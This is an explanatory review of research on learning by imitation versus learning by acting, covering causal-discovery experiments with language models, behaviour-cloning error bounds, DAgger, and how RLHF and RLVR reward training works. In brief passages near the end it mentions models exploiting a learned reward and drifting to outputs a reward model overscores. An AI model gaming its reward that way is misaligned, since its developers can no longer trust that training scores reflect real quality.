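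A learner also cannot find out from recordings of other people how well it would follow up its own moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the share of diamond starts rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

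These arguments give some support to the strongest claim, that a learner must itself act while it is learning. They support it only when the records of its teachers leave out something the teachers relied on, or when the teachers played worse than the learner could. Even then, a live teacher may be able to help instead.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

In the main reply, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether an agent could learn to experiment from recordings and then investigate an unfamiliar system. They argue that this is possible in principle, because an agent can copy a routine, such as changing each variable in turn, without knowing how the new system works. The results then contain the information it needs to choose well, provided it has learned how to use such results.

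In the simplest test, the system had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every episode. The agent had five steps in which it could set any variable to −4 or 4 and watch the others. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible. The training recordings came from an expert program that changed each variable once, worked out the links and took the best action. The agent learned only by imitating the expert's actions.

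The training episodes included 1,277 patterns of links. D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D, and the goal was to make E large. The best action was sometimes to change D itself and sometimes to change a variable that influenced D. The network had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, so what it had learned about the other variables did not automatically apply to D.

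The agent earned close to the maximum reward in both kinds of test. Simpler strategies also earn something, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four of them:

- repeat whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value
- repeat whichever experiment changed the goal variable most, reversing the direction if the change was downwards
- change the variable with the strongest correlation with the goal variable
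- do the same after controlling for the other variables

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these. It evidently used the results of its experiments to discover a link that was absent from training.

But the agents still had to intervene at test time. Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested agents that could not experiment. Some skipped that phase entirely, and others only watched the variables vary by themselves. The agents that watched did better than those that skipped the phase, but both did much worse than agents that could experiment, even on patterns of links like those in training.

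In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to test only those, including in combinations it had never seen. The agent generalised less well when trained on 428 patterns of links instead of 1,277, and poorly when trained on 195.

These results count against the claim that a learner must act while learning, at least for the skill of experimenting on small, simple systems. They support the claim that it must be able to act once it is in use. They are also compatible with the prize-or-frog argument, because the two experts relied on different kinds of information. The expert with the boxes knew something missing from the recordings. The expert with the five variables relied on experiments that were in the recordings, so an imitator that repeats those experiments has the same grounds for its final choice as the expert.

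Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. In a text game with three objects, the model could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing it brought a reward. Only one of the three features counted in each game. The prompt contained four example games, which covered two of the features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla generally succeeded if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, but not without them. If the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as the answer was clear, the model did much worse when the feature left out of the examples was texture. Texture came last in the order of testing, so those examples never showed two failed experiments in a row.

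Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, argued that a system that only fits observed data can never get beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that learning passively is not the same as learning from observational data, since someone who reads a chemistry paper is still learning from experimental results. Ordinary text often includes explanations and reports of experiments, but it cannot contain the result of an experiment that nobody has done, such as changing one setting on a machine built yesterday.

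### People who explore and people who watch

A learner who designs an experiment may get more from the result than someone who only sees it. Psychologists test this with pairs of people. One person chooses what to try and the other sees the same trials and results, so any difference in what they learn cannot come from the evidence.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a study of 306 adults. Participants saw a machine and four objects, and had to work out which objects were "nexioms" and how nexioms switched the machine on. Either any single nexiom was enough, or the machine needed all of them together. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there were 32 hypotheses.

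The study had three groups of 102, each split evenly between the rules. Explorers chose which combinations to test and when to stop. Each watcher saw one explorer's tests and results. Passive proposers thought up their own tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead. When the machine needed all the nexioms, 69% of explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of watchers and 12% of proposers. The shares who identified the rule itself were 82%, 69% and 57%, respectively. When one nexiom was enough, all three groups generally did better, and explorers were still ahead.

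Explorers probably did better because each result answered a question they had in mind at the time. Proposers, who thought up tests but saw the results of different ones, did worse than people who had only watched. This suggests that thinking up tests does not help unless one sees their results. The comparison may exaggerate how little thinking up tests helps, though, because seeing the answer to a different question is confusing.

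Acting helped these adults considerably but was not necessary, since almost half of the watchers found the objects in the harder condition. The adults had also spent decades acting in the world, so the study shows how they learned one new rule, not whether someone could acquire the general ability to learn such rules by watching.

Samiei and colleagues gave the explorers' task to six language models as well, with 24 trials for each rule. A trial counted as a success if the model got both the objects and the rule right:

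| | Machine needs all nexioms | One nexiom is enough |
|---|---|---|
| People who explored | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

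GPT-5 did better than the average explorer under both rules, and newer models have since overtaken it. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans, but they define these as the participants who got everything right. GPT-5's parameters did not change during the task, so a fixed model can find out something new by acting. This fits the claim that a system needs to be able to act once it is in use. It is only weak evidence about whether the system must act while it is learning, because developers had already trained GPT-5 with rewards. The study also had no group of models that only watched, so it cannot show whether choosing the tests helped the models.

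An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025), did compare learning from random examples with learning from self-chosen queries. It asked GPT-4o to work out three kinds of hidden rules: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, rules for which strings of letters are allowed, and an equation for how much a buyer values a basket of goods. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples, while a statistical algorithm designed for the task kept improving up to a hundred. When GPT-4o started with ten examples and then chose its own queries, it kept improving.

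Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from these sessions as ready-made data. It scored lower on all three tasks than when it had made the queries itself. This resembles the human result, but GPT-4o had also written out its current hypothesis and analysis between rounds when it made the queries, and it did not do so when it received the data. Some of the advantage may therefore come from pausing to analyze each result, which a reader of somebody else's experiments can also do.

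### Language models as experimenters

Two studies from May 2026 tested how well newer models discover causes, but only one let them run experiments. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives measurements of imaginary crystals and can then change the properties of one of them, such as its temperature or radiation. It must then predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeys the same hidden equations, and state which properties influence which. The equations are new in every episode, so the model cannot recall the answer from its training text.

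With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes when it could only observe, and in 80% when it could also intervene. But it described the causal links more accurately when it could do both. Yang and colleagues scored these descriptions from 0 to 1, penalizing missing and false links, and the model scored 0.47 with observation alone and 0.80 with both. Interventions alone worked badly because the model had little to guide its first choices.

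The two measures diverge for the same reason the tomato table misled the neighbour. A reliable correlation is enough for the model to fill in the frequency when it is given all the other properties of the final crystal, but it needs the causal links to predict what would happen if somebody changed the crystal. Whether a system has to act once it is in use therefore depends partly on whether its job is to predict things or to change them.

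Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative interventions. Its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct with four variables, and from 24% to 44% with six, but its accounts of how the variables were linked got worse. They conclude that such data cannot replace a model's own choice of interventions. But the ready-made interventions differed from the ones the model would have chosen, so this was not a paired comparison. The models also tended to stop too early, leaving about half of their allowed interventions unused. A single instruction to check the final hypothesis against the data raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy with four variables from 48% to 60%.

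*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), the other May study, uses "intervention" in a different sense. Its models are given a list of correlations and judge whether a causal statement follows from it. An outer program keeps a probability for each possible set of causal links and prompts the model with questions such as whether C would change if somebody set A. With this procedure, one model, GLM-5.1, improved from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. But the answers come from the model, not from a system that somebody has changed, so they can't add information that wasn't already in the list or the model. The gain shows that dividing a hard inference into small steps helps, which doesn't bear on whether acting is necessary.

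Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that ordinary fine-tuning and prompting cannot separate causal hypotheses whose descriptions are nearly identical. The proof covers only the "lazy" regime, in which training hardly changes a network's internal features. They also cite a small fine-tuned model that scored 92.0 on the same test. On a second test with larger systems, the new method did much better than fine-tuned models, but every correct answer was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

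A model that can run experiments may still run them badly. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tested 13 models over 6,727 episodes. Each model had a limited budget for observations and experiments, and had to find out which variables directly affected an outcome and by how much. The variables had random names, so the models could not use the names to guess the answer. To show that a variable has a direct effect, an experimenter has to hold the others fixed, because otherwise the effect may pass through one of them.

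The models often designed their experiments poorly. In episodes where all the relationships were linear, Liu and colleagues found that 94.4% of the errors with an identifiable cause came from the design of the experiments rather than the interpretation of the results. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of correct answers from 17% to 78%, but mostly because the models tried more variables. Even with the largest budget, they ran a properly controlled experiment in only 15% of the linear episodes.

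Yet one mid-range model identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given data from well-controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 when given the same amount of badly controlled data. In this task, the quality of the evidence mattered more than who gathered it, which counts against the idea that a learner can only understand its own experiments. In many cases, the models did not need experiments. No variables were hidden, and in 80% of the linear episodes with stored observations, the model had collected enough data to identify the causes but did not do the necessary calculation.

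Older statistical methods can still be better than language models at using interventions to find causes. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared language models with a classical algorithm that finds links from patterns of correlation and then chooses interventions to settle their direction. On a score out of 100 for links with the right direction, the algorithm got 42.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 31.7, GPT-5.4 got 22.9 and randomly drawn links got 23.6. Deb and colleagues describe these results as a calibration of the test, whose difficulty they were still adjusting.

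A model can learn to choose better experiments from the results of earlier ones. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to propose interventions on simulated systems. At each step, the model suggested four interventions, and a program measured how much each would improve a separate learner's predictions. Training then made the best suggestion more likely and the worst less likely. On a system with five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a statistical method that plans experiments to gain the most information. The model came to direct 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of variables that had more than one cause, as recommended in theory, without being instructed to.

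The model had some help, because it was given which variables affected which, and only the strength and form of the effects were unknown. It could also try all four suggestions on the simulated system before committing to one, which in a laboratory would mean doing four experiments. The study shows that acting during training can teach a model to experiment well, but it did not test whether the model could have learned the same strategy by imitating a good experimenter, as the agents of Lampinen and colleagues did.

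## Imitating experts compared with practising and correcting errors

Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to run useful experiments purely by imitating an expert. Whether imitation can produce other kinds of competence depends on what a competent agent has to know, and on what happens when the agent makes small mistakes in copying the expert.

### What a competent agent has to know

Sutton complains that language models lack a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of long-term goals must have one. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that an action taken in a given state always has the same probability of each outcome.

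A goal in this setting is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives, and achieving any one of them counts as success. The failure rate $\delta$ is measured relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must reach it with probability at least 0.72.

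Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that somebody who knew only the agent's policy could calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/45} \approx 0.105$. For an agent equally good at goals of depth 201, the error would be at most about 0.053.

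The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. The agent uses its first move to bet on whether the gate will open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, then pulls the lever ten times. The gate opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 2 and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 3. From this switch, an observer can work out that the lever opens the gate between about 26% and 35% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so its choices give a less precise estimate of the probability.

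The agent can still know little about rare events. If $P = 0.001$, the same $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of 0.0067, nearly seven times $P$.

The result does not apply to purely myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next step. To open the gate on its next move, an agent only needs to know which lever is the most reliable, and it would choose that lever whether it worked 90% of the time or 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no useful limits on these probabilities. An agent with goals that take several steps has to compare chains of uncertain steps, so it needs to know how likely each step is to succeed.

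The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and can see the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ must be below 1/2, because an agent that settled every bet by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. In the example with $P = 0.5$, the largest possible error rises from about 0.105 to about 0.19.

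Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. If the agent can bet on either opening the gate on the first pull, with probability 0.3, or failing three times in a row, with probability 0.34, it should bet on the failures. If the second bet instead requires four failures in a row, its probability drops to 0.24, and the agent should bet on opening the gate. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the lever's success rate is between about 28% and 32%.

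One limitation of the extension to agents that cannot see everything is that the goals still refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent may reach a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state would not need to know anything about the environment behind its observations.

The theorem is about what a policy contains, however the agent learned it. Richens and colleagues trained agents on recordings of random actions in an environment with 20 states. Agents that learned from longer recordings could reach deeper goals, and their policies yielded more accurate models of the environment, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. No agent had practised using its own policy, but the recordings showed what followed each action.

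A language model that reliably completed long and varied tasks would therefore probably have a world model, even if it had learned only from text. The theorem doesn't prove this, because real computers and conversations don't satisfy its assumptions. It also doesn't show that an agent uses the information in its policy to plan.

### How small mistakes grow

Behaviour cloning aims to produce a competent policy by copying an expert. Engineers record what the expert observed and did, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning in which the experts are writers and the actions are the words they wrote.

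Imitation can fail because the recordings contain only the situations that the expert got into. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tried behaviour cloning in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The human expert's laps were nearly all alike, so they did not show how to recover from a mistake. The imitator kept falling off, and recording more laps did not help. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator sometimes ended up right against one and got stuck.

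Ross and Bagnell had already worked out how bad this can get. Take a task with $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and suppose that the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The imitator has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be up to 10, although the imitator matches the expert 99.9% of the time. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound guarantees nothing, because it rises to 1,000, the cost of getting every step wrong.

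The picture improves if the imitator has the error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it gets itself into:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1 instead of 10. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back within a second or two, so $u$ is small. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

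### Practising with an expert on hand

To achieve a low error rate in its own situations, the learner needs examples from them. Ross and colleagues designed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect these examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recording.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, mistakes included, and records every situation it gets into.
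3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that they would have taken.
4. The learner adds the labelled examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the engineers keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

In the early rounds, the expert can also sometimes take control, because a very poor policy may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

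The kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of about 1,000 examples. A kart trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The learner playing Mario also learned to get him unstuck, because its later training data included the times he had been stuck. Mario still covered only about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

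Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, which is closer to what a language model does. The program read a word one letter at a time and could use the previous letter as a clue. Without this clue, it recognised 82% of letters. Trained with the correct previous letter always supplied, as in teacher forcing, it recognised 83.6%. When DAgger trained it on its own earlier guesses, some of them wrong, it recognised 85.5%. The improvement is modest, but a wrong guess did little damage here because it didn't change the image of the next letter.

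In DAgger, the learner acts and sees where its actions lead, but it never receives a reward. Instead, the expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. This resembles the remedy that Ortega and colleagues suggest for self-delusion. The drawbacks are that the expert must be available throughout training and the learner is still trained to match the expert rather than surpass them.

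### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the danger described by the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is smaller than people had thought. This matters for language models because they write thousands of tokens in a row, and at that length the bound would seem to make pretraining hopeless. The paper analyses behaviour cloning with log loss, which is the pretraining objective applied to the expert's actions.

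Their argument considers whole runs of a task instead of single steps. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, the two are in exactly the same situations. The chance that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. Now let $J$ be the expected total reward, and suppose that the reward for a run always lies between 0 and $R$. A run with a disagreement can lose at most $R$, so for an expert that never chooses at random

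$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le R \times \Pr(\text{they disagree at some point in the run})$$

If the imitator and the expert disagree in one run in a thousand, and a run has 100 steps worth at most 1 each, the average loss per run is at most 0.1, however many steps go wrong in the runs where they disagree.

What remains is to make disagreements rare. Foster and colleagues prove that after $N$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, the loss is at most

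$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\eta)}{N}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the learner is choosing among. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.014, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

This doesn't contradict the older bound. An imitator with an independent 0.1% chance of error at each of 100 steps will disagree with the expert in nearly 10% of runs, and could lose nearly 10 on average by either calculation. The new result is that the number of demonstrations needed to make such runs rare need not increase with the length of the task. It depends on several conditions:

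- **The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy.** If a small network imitates a much larger one, some error may remain however many demonstrations it sees, and the loss can grow with length again.
- **The learner must use the same parameters at every step**, as language models do. A learner with a separate policy for each step has far more to learn in a longer task, and correction by an expert can then help.
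- **The total reward must stay within a fixed range.** A proof that is either right or wrong meets this condition. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss may grow in proportion to length, but under the other conditions DAgger cannot generally avoid that either.

The formula also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, but human writers do not. If the expert's choices vary, the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$, so cutting it to a tenth may take a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many.

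Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with length, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. But the gap did grow when a small language model learned to close brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the task, since longer strings of brackets require a more complex policy. Much ordinary writing probably also gets harder with length. A long proof, for example, is usually harder than a short one, in addition to giving its author more chances to make a mistake.

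Even in theory, practice still has some advantages over imitation. A cook might salt a soup by an elaborate private rule, then taste it and correct the seasoning. An imitator working from recordings has to learn the elaborate rule, but a learner that practises with the cook's advice can salt badly at first and learn only how to correct it, which may be far easier. Foster and colleagues construct an artificial task with this structure. In another of their tasks, the learner can go to a place that reveals which policy the expert is following. The expert never needs to go there, so the recordings don't show it, and DAgger doesn't find it either because it does not explore deliberately.

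The reply also works better for words than for movements. An imitator can choose exactly the same word as the expert, but it can hardly turn a steering wheel by exactly the same angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A deviation that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Exponential growth can occur even in a system that would settle down if left alone, because the imitator's attempts to control it increase the error.

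The proof applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, if the resulting policy is smooth and doesn't choose at random. In the example used for the proof, more complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several movements at a time, can avoid the problem. The proof also describes a worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a walking figure that also had continuous movements, and its imitator did not get worse over longer runs.

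### When checking is easier than producing

Developers get better language models by also training them on their own outputs, which is puzzling if log loss makes copying so effective. In RLHF, the reward model that scores these outputs learns raters' preferences from comparisons between pairs of outputs. All its information about those preferences comes from the comparisons and its earlier training. Developers could instead train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

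In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised assumptions. They then compared the routes on summarising online posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and training method. For the indirect route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the language model learned to prefer the best to the worst. This route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o.

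Swamy and colleagues tried to explain the gap by ruling out alternatives. Extra training on the original comparisons did not close it. Practising on nearly three times as many posts did not help the model much either, though one might expect a larger benefit if the quantity of its own samples were what helped.

The remaining explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. To recognise a good route, a learner only has to know that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, whereas to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every junction. A limited number of examples may be enough to learn how to check routes but not how to produce them. The learner can then generate routes, check them, and keep the ones that pass. Swamy and colleagues describe this as narrowing the search to policies that do well by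 some simple standard.

For summaries, the researchers found that a reward model much smaller than the language model was almost as good at picking the best of several attempts as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. They also predicted that practice would lose its advantage when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan, and practice improved the results by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, practice brought no improvement. The score in that test depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with one that a person had written. Nobody can check that without knowing the person's summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out.

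These experiments used small models on one kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. Their explanation applies to checks that the model has to learn from existing data. When a program runs the model's code and reports an error, the report can also contain information that was not in any dataset.

The explanation differs from the one behind DAgger. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover from mistakes accounts for the gain in ordinary text generation, because a model can't usually take back a word it has written. That objection is weaker for a model that reasons at length before it answers and can abandon a failed approach. Such a model is more like the kart, because it has to recover from its own mistakes. Polished proofs seldom include any mistakes, let alone the ones this model tends to make.

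### Covering one's own mistakes

On-policy data, which comes from the learner's own current behaviour, is especially useful because it covers the mistakes that learner makes. Two networks trained on the same laps may drift off the track at different bends, so the expert cannot know beforehand which recoveries to demonstrate to each. The mistakes also change during training, because a kart that no longer falls off at the first bend reaches the second, where it may make a new one.

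A teacher can partly make up for this by guessing where the student will go wrong and demonstrating how to recover. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids runaway errors if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of surrounding situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies exploratory demonstrations as a remedy. A driving instructor might deliberately let the car drift and then correct it, so that a student who only watches still learns how to recover. This works as long as the instructor can anticipate the student's mistakes.

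## How reward training of language models works

In DAgger, an expert has to show what to do in every situation the learner gets into. Reward training only needs something that can score the model's own outputs, so nobody has to show the model a better answer.

Developers train language models with rewards in three main ways, which differ in where the score comes from and how much the model observes before receiving it.

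| | RLHF | RLVR with a single answer | Multi-step agent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A supply of prompts | A supply of problems with a checking program | A computer, a database or the web |
| Action | A whole response | An answer, usually after written reasoning | A command, a search or a click |
| Outcome | The finished response | The answer passes or fails | The final state of the environment, or a final answer |
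| Reward | A score from a model of raters' preferences | Usually 1 or 0 | Usually 1 or 0, at the end |
| Does the action change the next observation? | No, the next prompt is unrelated | No, the model does not see the check | Yes, the model reads the result of each action |

### Scores from a model of human preferences

The standard recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It has three stages:

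1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which of two responses a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely.

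Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. The probability it gives to a person preferring A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $r_A$ is 2 and $r_B$ is 0.5, the predicted probability that a contractor chooses A is 82%. When a contractor chooses B, training lowers $r_A$ and raises $r_B$. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. No reward model could predict every choice, because people disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

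In the third stage, the language model $\pi$ does not simply maximise the score. It maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used such a penalty. Without it, the model may drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

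Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second answer gets

$$\frac{0.2\, e^{1/0.5}}{0.8\, e^{0/0.5} + 0.2\, e^{1/0.5}} = \frac{1.48}{2.28} \approx 0.65$$

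This policy scores 0.41 on the objective. The starting model scores 0.20, and a model that always gave the second answer would score no higher, because the penalty would cancel the extra reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would give the second answer almost every time. The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.0325 with larger reward models and 0.05 with smaller ones.

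OpenAI calls this environment a "bandit", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The player pulls an arm, collects any winnings, and faces the same machines again. Likewise, the model sees a prompt, writes a response, and gets a score. The episode then ends without a reply from a user, and the next prompt is random.

RLHF is close to a single choice among a huge number of possible responses. One can also count each token as a separate action, since it joins the text that the model reads next. But as *VinePPO* (2024) explains, the next state is just the old text plus the new token, and the reward is zero until the end. The model therefore gets no outside information while it writes. One can call the score a prejudged reward, since it reflects an opinion of the response before anyone has acted on it.

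Developers now often use RLHF as a finishing step. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a pretrained 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. RLHF came last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and the team wanted to give the model less time to exploit it. The team used a publicly available reward model and collected no new human ratings. The reward model could not reliably judge responses to complicated instructions, so the team left such prompts out of the RLHF stage.

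### Scores from a checking program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the name dates from autumn 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. R1's reward training took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% as many as the 2.8 million used for pretraining, but developers have since considerably increased the share of computing time spent on reward training.

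A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, and the program gives each a reward $r_i$. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Dividing by the sample standard deviation, as some teams do, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The parameters then move in the direction

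$$\sum_i \sum_t A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$. This makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely. A success on a hard problem counts for more than one on an easy problem. If only 1 attempt in 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, however, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reward training therefore needs a starting model good enough to succeed sometimes. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, 90% of groups of 8 attempts will include at least one success. That falls to 8% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, and to less than 0.1% if it solves it one time in 10,000.

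Before reward training, Chang and colleagues had their model imitate about 9 million examples, many of them written by other models. For the stage covering mathematics, science and logic puzzles, they removed problems that a stronger model never solved, since these might have no valid answer. They also removed problems that their own model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. During training, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the team kept applying the same limits. As the model improved, it began to solve problems that had been too hard, so the difficulty rose automatically. For programming problems, it made 64 attempts at each, which would give a model with a 1% success rate a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

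Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the starting point matters. Researchers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gave three versions of a model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by a little imitation training and identical reward training. The better a version could predict code beforehand, the more reward it earned.

When rewards can take values between 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. If one attempt in a group of 16 scores higher than the rest, which all score the same, it gets an advantage of +3.75 whether it is ahead by 1 or by 0.1, even if the 0.1 is only noise in the grading. Chang and colleagues trained a search agent with a noisy grader, both with and without the division, and the version without it did better at every test. Cursor also leaves out the division, because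 it would give trivial differences heavy weight in groups whose attempts were all equally correct.

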